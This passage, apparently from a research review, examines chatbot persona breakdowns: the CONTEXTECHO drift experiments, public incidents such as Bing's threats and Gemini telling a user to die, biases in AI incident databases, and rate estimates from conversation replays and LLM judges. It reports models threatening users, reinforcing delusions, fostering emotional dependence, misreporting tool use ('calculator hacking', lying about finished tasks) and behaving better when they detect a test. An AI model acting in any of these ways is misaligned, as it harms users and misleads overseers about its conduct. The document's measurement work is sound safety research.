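Fifteen turns is also short compared with the sessions programmers run when they leave an AI agent working for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such sessions, donated by 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The main test used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, such as running a command or editing a file.

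At 12 points in this session they copied the context, added a personal question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and recorded the reply. They then discarded the copy, so that the question could not affect later replies. For comparison, they put the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. An LLM judge gave each reply a score from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the style of an assistant). The drift gap at point *t* is

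$$\Delta_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal P}\left(J^{\text{filler}}_{t,q}-J^{\text{real}}_{t,q}\right)$$

where *J* is the judge's score for question *q*, and the main set of questions contains five.

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had an average gap of at least 0.30. With five questions, a gap of 0.30 means the same as one answer losing 1.5 points while the others stay the same. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, so not all newer models are steadier.

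This is a much milder change than a persona breakdown. One model declined to name a favourite language after the filler but chose Python after the real session. The comparison shows that the context affected the answer, but not that the developer would have objected to it. Ding and colleagues also found that long sessions could cause minor problems, making some models wordier or worse at following a simple formatting instruction.

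The session came from Claude Code, so most of the models were continuing a transcript that another company's model had written, and they may have picked up its style. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how all 23 models drift in their own sessions. Unrelated sessions and shuffled real sessions shifted the replies by similar amounts, which suggests that the effect comes from real coding material in general rather than from one session's history.

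Their analysis of all 57 sessions also gives little support to the idea that drift builds up gradually. The gap was present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. It did not disappear when the software summarised the earlier conversation to save space; the average change across 169 summaries was only −0.03 points.

The size of the effect in this larger test is uncertain. When Claude Sonnet 5 was tested, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165. But scores from judges in five model families differed even on whether the average gap was positive or negative. They were more consistent on which models drifted most.

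A short reminder inserted before the question brought nearly all the models back to the assistant's style. But the reminder included the claim that the models had no aesthetic preferences, and the judge then rewarded them for not expressing any, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. It shows that a recent instruction can override the effect of a long session, but not what caused that effect.

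The two studies may not be measuring the same thing. Lu and colleagues found that coding kept Qwen 3 32B near its default, while Ding and colleagues found a shift in the same model after all 57 of their sessions, most of which were coding. The difference could come from session length or from the measures, since Lu and colleagues looked at activations and Ding and colleagues looked at answers to personal questions. Ding and colleagues could not reproduce their behavioural scores by steering a model along one internal axis, so it is risky to treat the two kinds of drift as one.

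### Comparing the experiments with the original cases

A laboratory re-creation can show that a condition produces drift in the tested model, but not that the condition caused a past breakdown. Similarly, an investigator who sets fire to a sofa with a cigarette has shown that a cigarette can ignite that kind of sofa, but not that one started last week's fire. The chatbot in the past breakdown was also usually a different model, with its own system prompt, search tool and filters.

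Roose's conversation fits the Assistant Axis results well, because he kept asking Bing to reflect on its own nature, and Bing briefly went back to acting as a shopping assistant when he made a practical request for help buying a rake. The experiments make his questions about Bing's nature a more plausible cause of the breakdown. Stronger evidence would require showing that Bing itself broke down more often with such questions than without them, but outsiders can no longer use the 2023 version. Microsoft could replay the old conversations if it has kept the model and the logs.

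The death message that Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy does not fit the experiment's results well. He was asking about homework, and practical questions kept the three models in the experiment close to their default persona. His case may have had a different cause, or Gemini may respond to such questions differently from those models.

The 2025 episode in which Gemini wrote despairing messages about a failed compiler looks more like the long coding sessions, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether failure leads a model to write such messages. A direct test would compare sessions of equal length, some where the repairs succeed and some where they fail. If failed repairs made today's Gemini more likely to insult itself, failure would be a good candidate for the cause of the 2025 episode, although the looping bug that Google blamed could still have produced the 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace".

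## How conversations become public cases

Testers can only try to reproduce breakdowns that become public, and most probably never do. The user has to notice that something is wrong, save the conversation and post it. Other people usually have to spread the post before a journalist reports it, and an incident database usually needs the journalist's article to add the case. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for AI incidents in general and notes that the biases at its stages multiply.

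### A model of publication

For breakdowns of one kind, *k*, the expected number of public cases is

$$E[C_k]=N_k\prod_{i=1}^{6}q_{k,i}$$

Here *N* is the number of breakdowns of that kind, and each *q* is the probability that a breakdown passes step *i* given that it passed all the earlier steps, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent.

Suppose a chatbot produces 200,000 threats and 200,000 gloomy replies in which it calls itself useless and gives up. The numbers in this example are invented.

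| Step | Threats that pass | Threats left | Gloomy replies that pass | Gloomy replies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It occurs | – | 200,000 | – | 200,000 |
| The user notices | 80% | 160,000 | 40% | 80,000 |
| The user saves it | 50% | 80,000 | 25% | 20,000 |
| The user posts it | 25% | 20,000 | 12.5% | 2,500 |
| Others spread it | 5% | 1,000 | 2% | 50 |
| A journalist reports it | 20% | 200 | 8% | 4 |
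| A database records it | 50% | 100 | 25% | 1 |

A researcher who counted the database entries would find 100 threats for every gloomy reply, although the chatbot produced both equally often. A threat is only two or two and a half times as likely as a gloomy reply to pass each step, so someone who examined only one step would not expect such a large distortion.

Some cases skip steps. Kevin Roose could publish his conversation with Bing in the New York Times himself, without needing strangers to spread it. A viral post also encourages other users to look for similar replies and post them, so cases tend to appear in bursts even if breakdowns occur at a steady rate.

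### What helps a breakdown spread

A threatening conversation is more likely to get through nearly every step toward becoming a public case, because a threat is hard to overlook and easy to turn into a headline. Mengesha and colleagues' example of an incident that is very likely to reach a database is a US chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. Bing's outbursts in February 2023 fit this description almost exactly.

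Humour probably matters most when users decide what to post and share. Gemini's 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace" were funny as well as alarming, and a single gloomy sentence about a failed compiler would have had much less appeal.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, notes that incidents reported in the media are likely to be surprising or controversial. The first chatbot to insist that a user has the year wrong is therefore more newsworthy than the fiftieth, even if the fiftieth behaves worse.

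A conversation reaches more people when the user is well known. Marvin von Hagen had already leaked Bing's instructions when the chatbot called him a potential threat, and the Washington Post opened an article with his exchange. An unknown user might have received the same reply and shown it only to a few friends.

A launch can draw attention to an old case. Mollman reported Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney three months after the complaint appeared, once the new Bing had made the chatbot famous. A launch also brings in new users, which increases both the number of breakdowns and the chance that each becomes public. A burst of cases after a launch therefore doesn't show that the new version is worse.

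### Were hostile replies overrepresented?

Commenters argued about this kind of selection when Evan Hubinger posted his collection of Bing's failures on LessWrong in February 2023. One wrote that hostile and threatening replies were "wildly overrepresented" in the collection compared with other behavior Microsoft would not want from Bing, and guessed that most of Bing's unwanted replies just contained invented sources.

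Hubinger answered that the hostility was surprising because ChatGPT also made up sources but was very hard to get to threaten anyone. He also thought hostility was the more serious failure from Microsoft's point of view. The commenter disagreed, because a customer who lost money by believing a false answer might sue, but accepted that Hubinger's reasoning explained why he had included so many hostile examples.

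The commenter was right that the collection cannot show what share of Bing's failures were hostile. But Hubinger's main claim, that Bing threatened users more readily than ChatGPT did, did not depend on that share. To support it, he needed some authentic threats from Bing and a reason to think that ChatGPT made fewer.

The publication model gives the comparison some support. ChatGPT was already open to everyone, while Bing was still in a limited preview, and a threat from ChatGPT would also have been novel and menacing. If ChatGPT had threatened people as readily as Bing did, users would probably have posted plenty of examples. Journalists were watching Bing especially closely that month, which weakens the argument somewhat. Another commenter thought that none of the prompts in the screenshots would get remotely similar replies from ChatGPT. Anyone could have tried those prompts on ChatGPT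 at the time, which would have been a better test than comparing collections of screenshots.

### Why case counts rise and fall

If breakdowns double in a year while the chance that each becomes public falls to a fifth of its earlier level, the number of public cases falls by 60%. The developer could cite the drop as proof that its fixes had worked, when people had only lost interest in strange chatbots.

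*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests, only as a guess, that underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of extra attention.

The number of reported cases can also rise while a chatbot improves. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Their estimates imply that, over the same period, the share of relevant conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of such conversations tripled.

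Those percentages are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's results for "challenging" conversations to all relevant conversations and to other companies' chatbots. They calculated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. Still, the estimates show how entries could rise nearly tenfold even as the chatbots improved.

### Quiet failures and private chats

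When Gemini told Vidhay Reddy to die, one screenshot was enough to show it. If a companion chatbot (one built for friendship or romance) becomes possessive over six weeks, each screenshot may look fairly normal. Posting the whole conversation could show the change, but it would also expose the user's own messages, which may be far more embarrassing than the chatbot's.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children from three public repositories. It notes that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone can report, so the repositories probably undercount them. Every account came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than directly from a child. A 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, so this gap in reporting concerns a common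 activity.

Private chats often become public only after serious harm. Most of the self-harm entries that Mengesha and colleagues found in the OECD's monitor covered actual physical harm or the lawsuits that followed, or were general articles about the problem. A chat's chance of becoming public depends on what later happened to the user. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people and one of them dies, that person's conversation is the most likely to reach a court. A researcher who studied only conversations that reached court would greatly overestimate how often the advice ends in death.

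### What the incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send it links, mostly to news articles. By 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, and most contributors submit articles they happen to read. *From Incidents to Insights* warns that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the database, almost all of them through reports in English.

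Human editors then check for harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for more than a false or offensive reply before treating a case as an incident, such as psychological injury, repeated harmful interaction or a person who relied on the reply. If a chatbot insults a programmer who laughs and posts the screenshot, the case probably does not qualify. The database can therefore leave out a real persona breakdown even if millions of people have seen it.

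Editors also decide how many events to group into one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 477* gathers six reports on Bing under one entry, including Roose's column and the Washington Post article about von Hagen. Gemini's message to Reddy, one reply in one conversation, also has one entry. Counting the reports under each entry doesn't correct for this difference, because *From Incidents to Insights* found that the number of reports does not reliably measure media attention. Some later cases may not get a separate entry, since editors can list an event as a "variant" of the first incident if it involves the same system and similar causes and harms.

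The Bing entry's title includes the phrase "Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users", which repeats the link to long sessions that Microsoft had proposed without publishing a test. A researcher who later searched the titles for signs that long conversations cause trouble would partly be counting an editor's choice of words.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the database's editors (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) write that public reports often lack technical details, and that it may be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Editors can also disagree about the same case. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of incident databases because people classify incidents and harms differently.

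The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. Mengesha and colleagues report that the monitor held 9,218 incidents in 2026, about six times as many as the AI Incident Database.

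Part of that difference comes from duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A breakdown, the developer's apology a week later and a lawsuit the next year could become three entries. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the 77 entries for 2025, only three individual cases remained.

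A single entry can also represent many events. In the AI Incident Database, the same researchers found 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025. An automated assessment converted these into between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all came from two entries, one about OpenAI's figures on users with signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot personas designed to promote harm.

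*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. These companies also tend to have many users, and so more chances for something to go wrong. Their large share of the entries therefore reflects both how much their products are used and how much attention they receive, in unknown proportions.

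### How Microsoft's explanation entered a database

In February 2024, Microsoft blamed crafted prompts for Copilot's taunts, but Colin Fraser disputed this. The OECD's AI incidents monitor has at least three entries on the episode.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* states as fact that Copilot "was maliciously manipulated through a crafted prompt". That may be a fair description of the entry's main subject, a godlike persona that demanded obedience. But the entry also covers aggressive replies to users with post-traumatic stress disorder. One user who had mentioned the disorder had asked Copilot not to use emojis, which does not sound like the same exploit.

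The summary of another OECD entry attributes the incidents to prompt injection, the use of crafted input to override a model's instructions. But according to the explanation below it, at least one user reported harmful replies without such manipulation. Anyone who collected only the summaries would miss this contradiction. A third OECD entry correctly presents manipulation only as Microsoft's claim.

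The monitor's method makes such mistakes likely. A language model writes each summary from three articles that the system picks by outlet ranking, and the OECD does not independently verify what the articles say. The OECD has been applying this method to older entries too. If the three articles lead with the company's statement, the summary may present it as the cause. Davalos and Bass quoted Fraser's denial, but a summary of three other articles could easily leave it out.

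A researcher who tabulated causes from the three summaries could count the same episode three times, as two cases of manipulation and one dispute. The episode is not among the four incidents listed on the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot* page, though editors may have filed it under another name.

### The comparison with drug side effects

Reports of drug side effects lack the same denominator. Patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but these reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble. The FDA warns users of its public database that it has not verified the reports, that many are duplicates, and that a report does not prove the drug caused the event. It also warns them not to use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs.

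Attention also affects these reports. In an explanation of its earlier reporting system, the FDA says that publicity and how long a product has been on the market can influence whether anyone reports an event. A side effect covered on the evening news may prompt hundreds of reports from patients who had previously thought nothing of it.

The reports are useful for finding safety signals, hints that a drug may cause a problem and deserves further study. Gerald Dal Pan, an FDA official, said this when the agency launched a searchable version of its database, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. He also cautioned that this version left out the written accounts of individual cases, which can contain important information. The equivalent for a chatbot would be counting database entries without reading the transcripts.

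One common way to look for signals is the reporting odds ratio, which can remove some of the bias. Suppose the expected number of reports of failure *k* from chatbot *j* is the true number, *N*, multiplied by the attention that the chatbot receives, *a*, and the attention that the failure receives, *b*. For threats (*t*) and made-up sources (*m*) from chatbots *A* and *B*, the ratio is then

$$\frac{N_{At}\,a_A b_t\,/\,N_{Am}\,a_A b_m}{N_{Bt}\,a_B b_t\,/\,N_{Bm}\,a_B b_m}=\frac{N_{At}/N_{Am}}{N_{Bt}/N_{Bm}}$$

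All the attention terms cancel when we compare the two chatbots' ratios of threats to made-up sources. Suppose chatbot *A* has 40 reported threats and 10 reported made-up sources, while *B* has 20 and 100. The ratio is 4 for *A* and 0.2 for *B*, so threats would be 20 times as common relative to made-up sources in *A* as in *B*, even if the press reports threats more readily and covers *A* far more.

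Hubinger's comparison of Bing with ChatGPT has roughly this form, but the cancellation would probably fail for Bing. Once Bing was famous for hostility, its threats drew more attention than its general fame and the general appeal of threats would predict. That extra attention does not cancel, so it inflates the ratio. A high ratio could also mean that *A* rarely makes up sources, because the calculation omits the number of ordinary conversations.

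Researchers can follow up a signal about a drug by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to search for threats in a large sample of ordinary conversations, including those no user thought worth saving. Developers hold most of those conversations, and existing laws seldom require them to report a persona breakdown. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law and New York's forthcoming one cover only the largest developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control.

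## Estimating how often breakdowns happen

Dividing the number of recorded breakdowns by the number of users doesn't show how often breakdowns happen, because the records include only those that became public. By February 2026 more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose journalists and databases had recorded 90 ChatGPT breakdowns over the previous year (an invented figure). Dividing 90 by 900 million gives one breakdown per ten million users. But if one in 1,000 breakdowns became public, there were 90,000, and if one in a million did, there were 90 million. The calculation also compares a year of cases with a week of users, and it counts someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who talked to ChatGPT every night.

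OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched large samples of ordinary conversations for signs of trouble. None of the studies below specifically counts persona breakdowns, so this section uses the closest categories they do count.

### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how much the unit matters. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. The average number of such messages per affected user is

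$$k=\frac{p_{\text{message}}\times M}{p_{\text{user}}}$$

where *M* is the average number of messages a user sends in a week. If *M* is 20, which is an assumption, *k* is about three. If every user sent 20 messages and the signs were scattered at random among them, about 0.2% of users would show at least one. OpenAI's figure is about a third of that, so the messages probably cluster in the same people's conversations. Breakdowns should cluster too, since one hostile reply can lead to another.

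The share of people affected also depends on the period measured. If the same 0.07% of people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share over a year would also be 0.07%. If everyone had the same 0.07% chance each week, regardless of what happened in other weeks, it would be about 3.6%.

Sometimes the definition changes along with the unit. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Its figure for messages, 0.05%, also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts, so one figure shouldn't be divided by the other.

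### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measures what the chatbot does rather than what users reveal. Its method, Deployment Simulation, estimates a new model's rate of misbehavior before anyone outside the company uses the model.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep everything up to that point.
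2. They discard the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. An LLM judge, a language model used to classify large numbers of replies, checks the new reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge checks real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. Nobody chose these conversations for being strange, which is a great advantage over public cases. The replayed conversations also look real to the model, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both the real and the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional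 tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, when the rate after release was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their test set-up and the live product, which they may be able to fix.

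On average, the simulation was no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, though it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which makes it more useful for spotting a new problem than for measuring a stable one.

OpenAI's post describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning the researchers filed them publicly before seeing the results. They filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. On April 20, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they replaced it with forecasts from an improved simulation, which is still a fair test of accuracy.

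OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit probably reflects the sample size, since the researchers had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. A behaviour at that rate would appear about once in such a sample on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

A rare behaviour can still happen often if a chatbot writes enough messages. If it writes 100 million messages a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages will happen 500 times a day, or 182,500 times a year. If one case in 10,000 became public, there would be about 18 public cases a year. Alarming screenshots could therefore appear regularly even if the behaviour were only just common enough for OpenAI's method to detect.

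### The categories nearest to a breakdown

Four of the 20 categories come close to a persona breakdown. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | What the judge looks for | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Abuse, hostility or threats against a person or group | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot, or manipulating the user | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
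| Mental health | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Real-world experiences | Claiming to have had physical experiences, or to own things or know people | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

The harassment rate is about one reply in 1,600, but the published definition does not separate abuse of the user from abuse of someone else, or requested abuse from unrequested abuse. If a user asks for a vicious letter to his neighbour and the model writes it, the judge may count harassment, even though the chatbot's manner towards the user has not changed. Bing's scolding over the *Avatar* film would presumably count too. Incidents like Bing's could account for most of the harassment count or almost none of it.

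The harassment rate also misses some breakdowns, so it isn't an upper limit on how often they happen. When Gemini repeated "I am a disgrace", it was hostile only to itself. None of the 20 categories covers despair, and the self-harm category is about giving users dangerous help.

Emotional reliance is the nearest match for Bing's declarations of love to Kevin Roose, but it also covers a chatbot that fosters dependence in a calm, pleasant tone, which would be a very different problem. Claims of real-world experience range from a chatbot insisting that it is human to one mentioning that it has tried a recipe.

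The forecast was too low in all four categories, by a factor of 1.7 to 3, and the old model's rate would have been a better guess. The median error, a factor of 1.5, therefore understates the error for the behaviours that matter most here.

Measured rates also vary from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, rates varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A rate measured in March may be out of date by May, even if the model has the same name.

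The sample covers only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats. People have good reason to use Temporary Chats for intimate or embarrassing conversations, so the sample may miss some of the conversations where breakdowns are most likely.

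### What replaying one reply can miss

Deployment Simulation tests one new reply at the end of a conversation that the old model had with the user. In symbols, the forecast and the true rate are

$$\hat r=E_{h\sim D_{\text{old}}}\big[P_{\text{new}}(B\mid h)\big],\qquad r=E_{h\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[P_{\text{new}}(B\mid h)\big]$$

where *B* is the misbehaviour, *h* is the conversation so far, and *D* is the mix of conversations that users have with the old or the new model.

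Suppose a new model becomes slightly colder with each reply and insults the user in the tenth. A replay would replace its first nine replies with polite ones from the old model, so the new model may well stay polite and the test would miss the insult. A replay can also overestimate hostility, if the old model was hostile and the new one continues in the same tone.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This result is reassuring for fairly common behaviours that can appear in a single reply, but it is weaker evidence about a failure that appears only after two hours of conversation, because such conversations are a small part of any random sample.

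*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed much more troubled conversations. The researchers took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, gave various models the exact text up to a user's message, and recorded the next reply. Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran it again on the same text, it produced far less of the harmful behaviour than the originals contained.

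Moore and colleagues expected some of this drop because they had selected conversations that went badly. If someone collects all the dice that came up six and rolls them again, about five in six will show another number. The rest of the drop may come from conditions the replay did not restore, such as the system prompt, memory of earlier chats or the exact version of GPT-4o. They therefore warn that their test may underestimate how often some real chatbots behave this way. They also found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it received more of the earlier conversation, so leaving out early turns from a replay can also lower the rate.

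### Replaying public conversations

OpenAI's conversations are private, so outsiders cannot run Deployment Simulation as Williams and colleagues did. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each conversation, then compared the resulting rates in 19 categories with those in real ChatGPT use.

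The estimates were rough but informative. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report that estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. If WildChat gave a rate of 10 in 100,000, an average error would put the true rate at about 4 or 24 in 100,000. In the companion study, 95% of the estimates were off by a factor of about 11 or less, which would put the true rate between roughly 1 and 110 in 100,000.

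WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Its errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when few people used chatbots as agents, so WildChat is a poor place to look for cases like Gemini's despair over the compiler.

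It is also a poor place to look for cases like Roose's. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who knew that their chats would become public may have kept the more personal ones to themselves. By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 conversations can easily contain no example of a behaviour that occurs fewer than three times in 100,000.

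Outsiders normally cannot read a model's private reasoning, but this matters less for breakdowns than for other failures. The reasoning helps a judge decide whether the model was deceiving the user, yet without it the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. A threat is visible in the reply itself, so a judge looking for threats should lose even less accuracy.

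### Severe reality distortion in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, assessing whole conversations instead of single replies. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

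Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A conversation qualified if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. They calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. They consider this a likely lower bound, because users may never mention it to Claude.

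The most common mechanism was emphatic agreement with something the user already believed. If Claude tells a frightened man that his colleagues are certainly spying on him, it has departed from its intended character, so some of these conversations are persona breakdowns by any reasonable definition. But the rating would not count a chatbot that insulted him, and it can count information that Claude invents in its normal voice. The rate of persona breakdowns could therefore be well above or well below 0.076%.

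Rating whole conversations can reveal problems that a replay of one reply could miss. In most of the groups of conversations that distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a relationship that developed over several weeks of chats.

The rate also depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The share was under 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. So the same model could have a much higher rate in a companion app than in a programming tool.

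In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. This is another reason to distrust approval figures such as Microsoft's 71% for Bing.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI's October 2025 figures are the easiest to misuse because they describe users rather than the chatbot's behavior. Besides the estimates for psychosis, mania and suicidal intent, OpenAI reported possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* fairly described these as people whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The figures include a suicidal user even if ChatGPT answers with great care, but not a user whom it insults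 over the date of a film.

To estimate how many bad replies distressed users received, a researcher would need the share of these messages that ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI reported that the latest GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 92% of a set of mental-health conversations, which it had deliberately chosen because they were difficult. The remaining 8% therefore can't be multiplied by the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania to conclude that one message in 125,000 gets a bad reply. Choosing difficult conversations probably also made Mengesha and colleagues' percentages too high.

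OpenAI also estimated that its update had cut unsatisfactory replies to difficult mental-health conversations in real use by 65%. It did not give the starting rate, so this could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

The company warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved. Its February 2026 update gave the higher number of users and mentioned new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new percentages. Multiplying the old 0.07% by 900 million gives 630,000 people, an estimate that holds only if the rate did not change between October and February.

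The mental-health category in Deployment Simulation is closer to what a researcher would need, since it counts replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. GPT-5.4's rate was 5.2 in 100,000, and OpenAI's earlier figure for messages with signs of psychosis or mania was 10 in 100,000. Dividing one figure by the other would not give the share of those messages that ChatGPT mishandled, because the figures come from different months and different groups of users, and a reply can reinforce a paranoid belief in someone who shows no sign of psychosis.

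### When most of the flags are wrong

All these studies use software to find the cases, and even a good LLM judge can fail badly with rare behaviour. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is a breakdown. The judge catches 90% of breakdowns and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other replies. The probability that a flagged reply is a real breakdown is

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.00001\times0.9}{0.00001\times0.9+0.99999\times0.001}\approx0.9\%$$

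where *π* is the true rate, *s* is the share of breakdowns that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags.

A set of 100 million replies would include 1,000 breakdowns. The judge would catch 900 of them and also flag about 100,000 harmless replies, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A company that published the share of flagged replies as its breakdown rate would overstate that rate about a hundredfold. For half the flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless replies.

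In some categories, the real judges must wrongly flag a smaller share of replies than in this example. OpenAI's judge flagged 5.2 in every 100,000 replies for the mental-health category, so even if every flag was a mistake, it wrongly flagged only about 0.005% of replies. But most of those flags could still be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2025 post that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

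The same judge produced both the forecast and the rate it was compared with, so the median error of 1.5 times does not show that either is accurate. If the judge wrongly flagged 50 replies in 100,000 both times, the two rates would be close to each other and both far too high. Williams and colleagues write that OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier safety reports, but that the judges may still be imperfect.

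Agreement with human raters can also sound better than it is. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. With only four levels, that is a lenient test. A "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would pass, and the 0.076% figure depends on the boundary between those two levels. When asked to find users who treated Claude as their master, the judge also mistakenly flagged some who had ordered Claude to call them "Master".

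In a study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, Anthropic was satisfied when Claude and human raters agreed more than 80% of the time. Overall agreement is nearly useless for very rare behaviour. If one reply in 100,000 is a breakdown, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time. Researchers can learn more by reading a random sample of the flagged replies to see how many are real breakdowns, and a large sample of the rest to help estimate how many the judge missed.

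Human raters will not settle every case either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

### Who can check the figures

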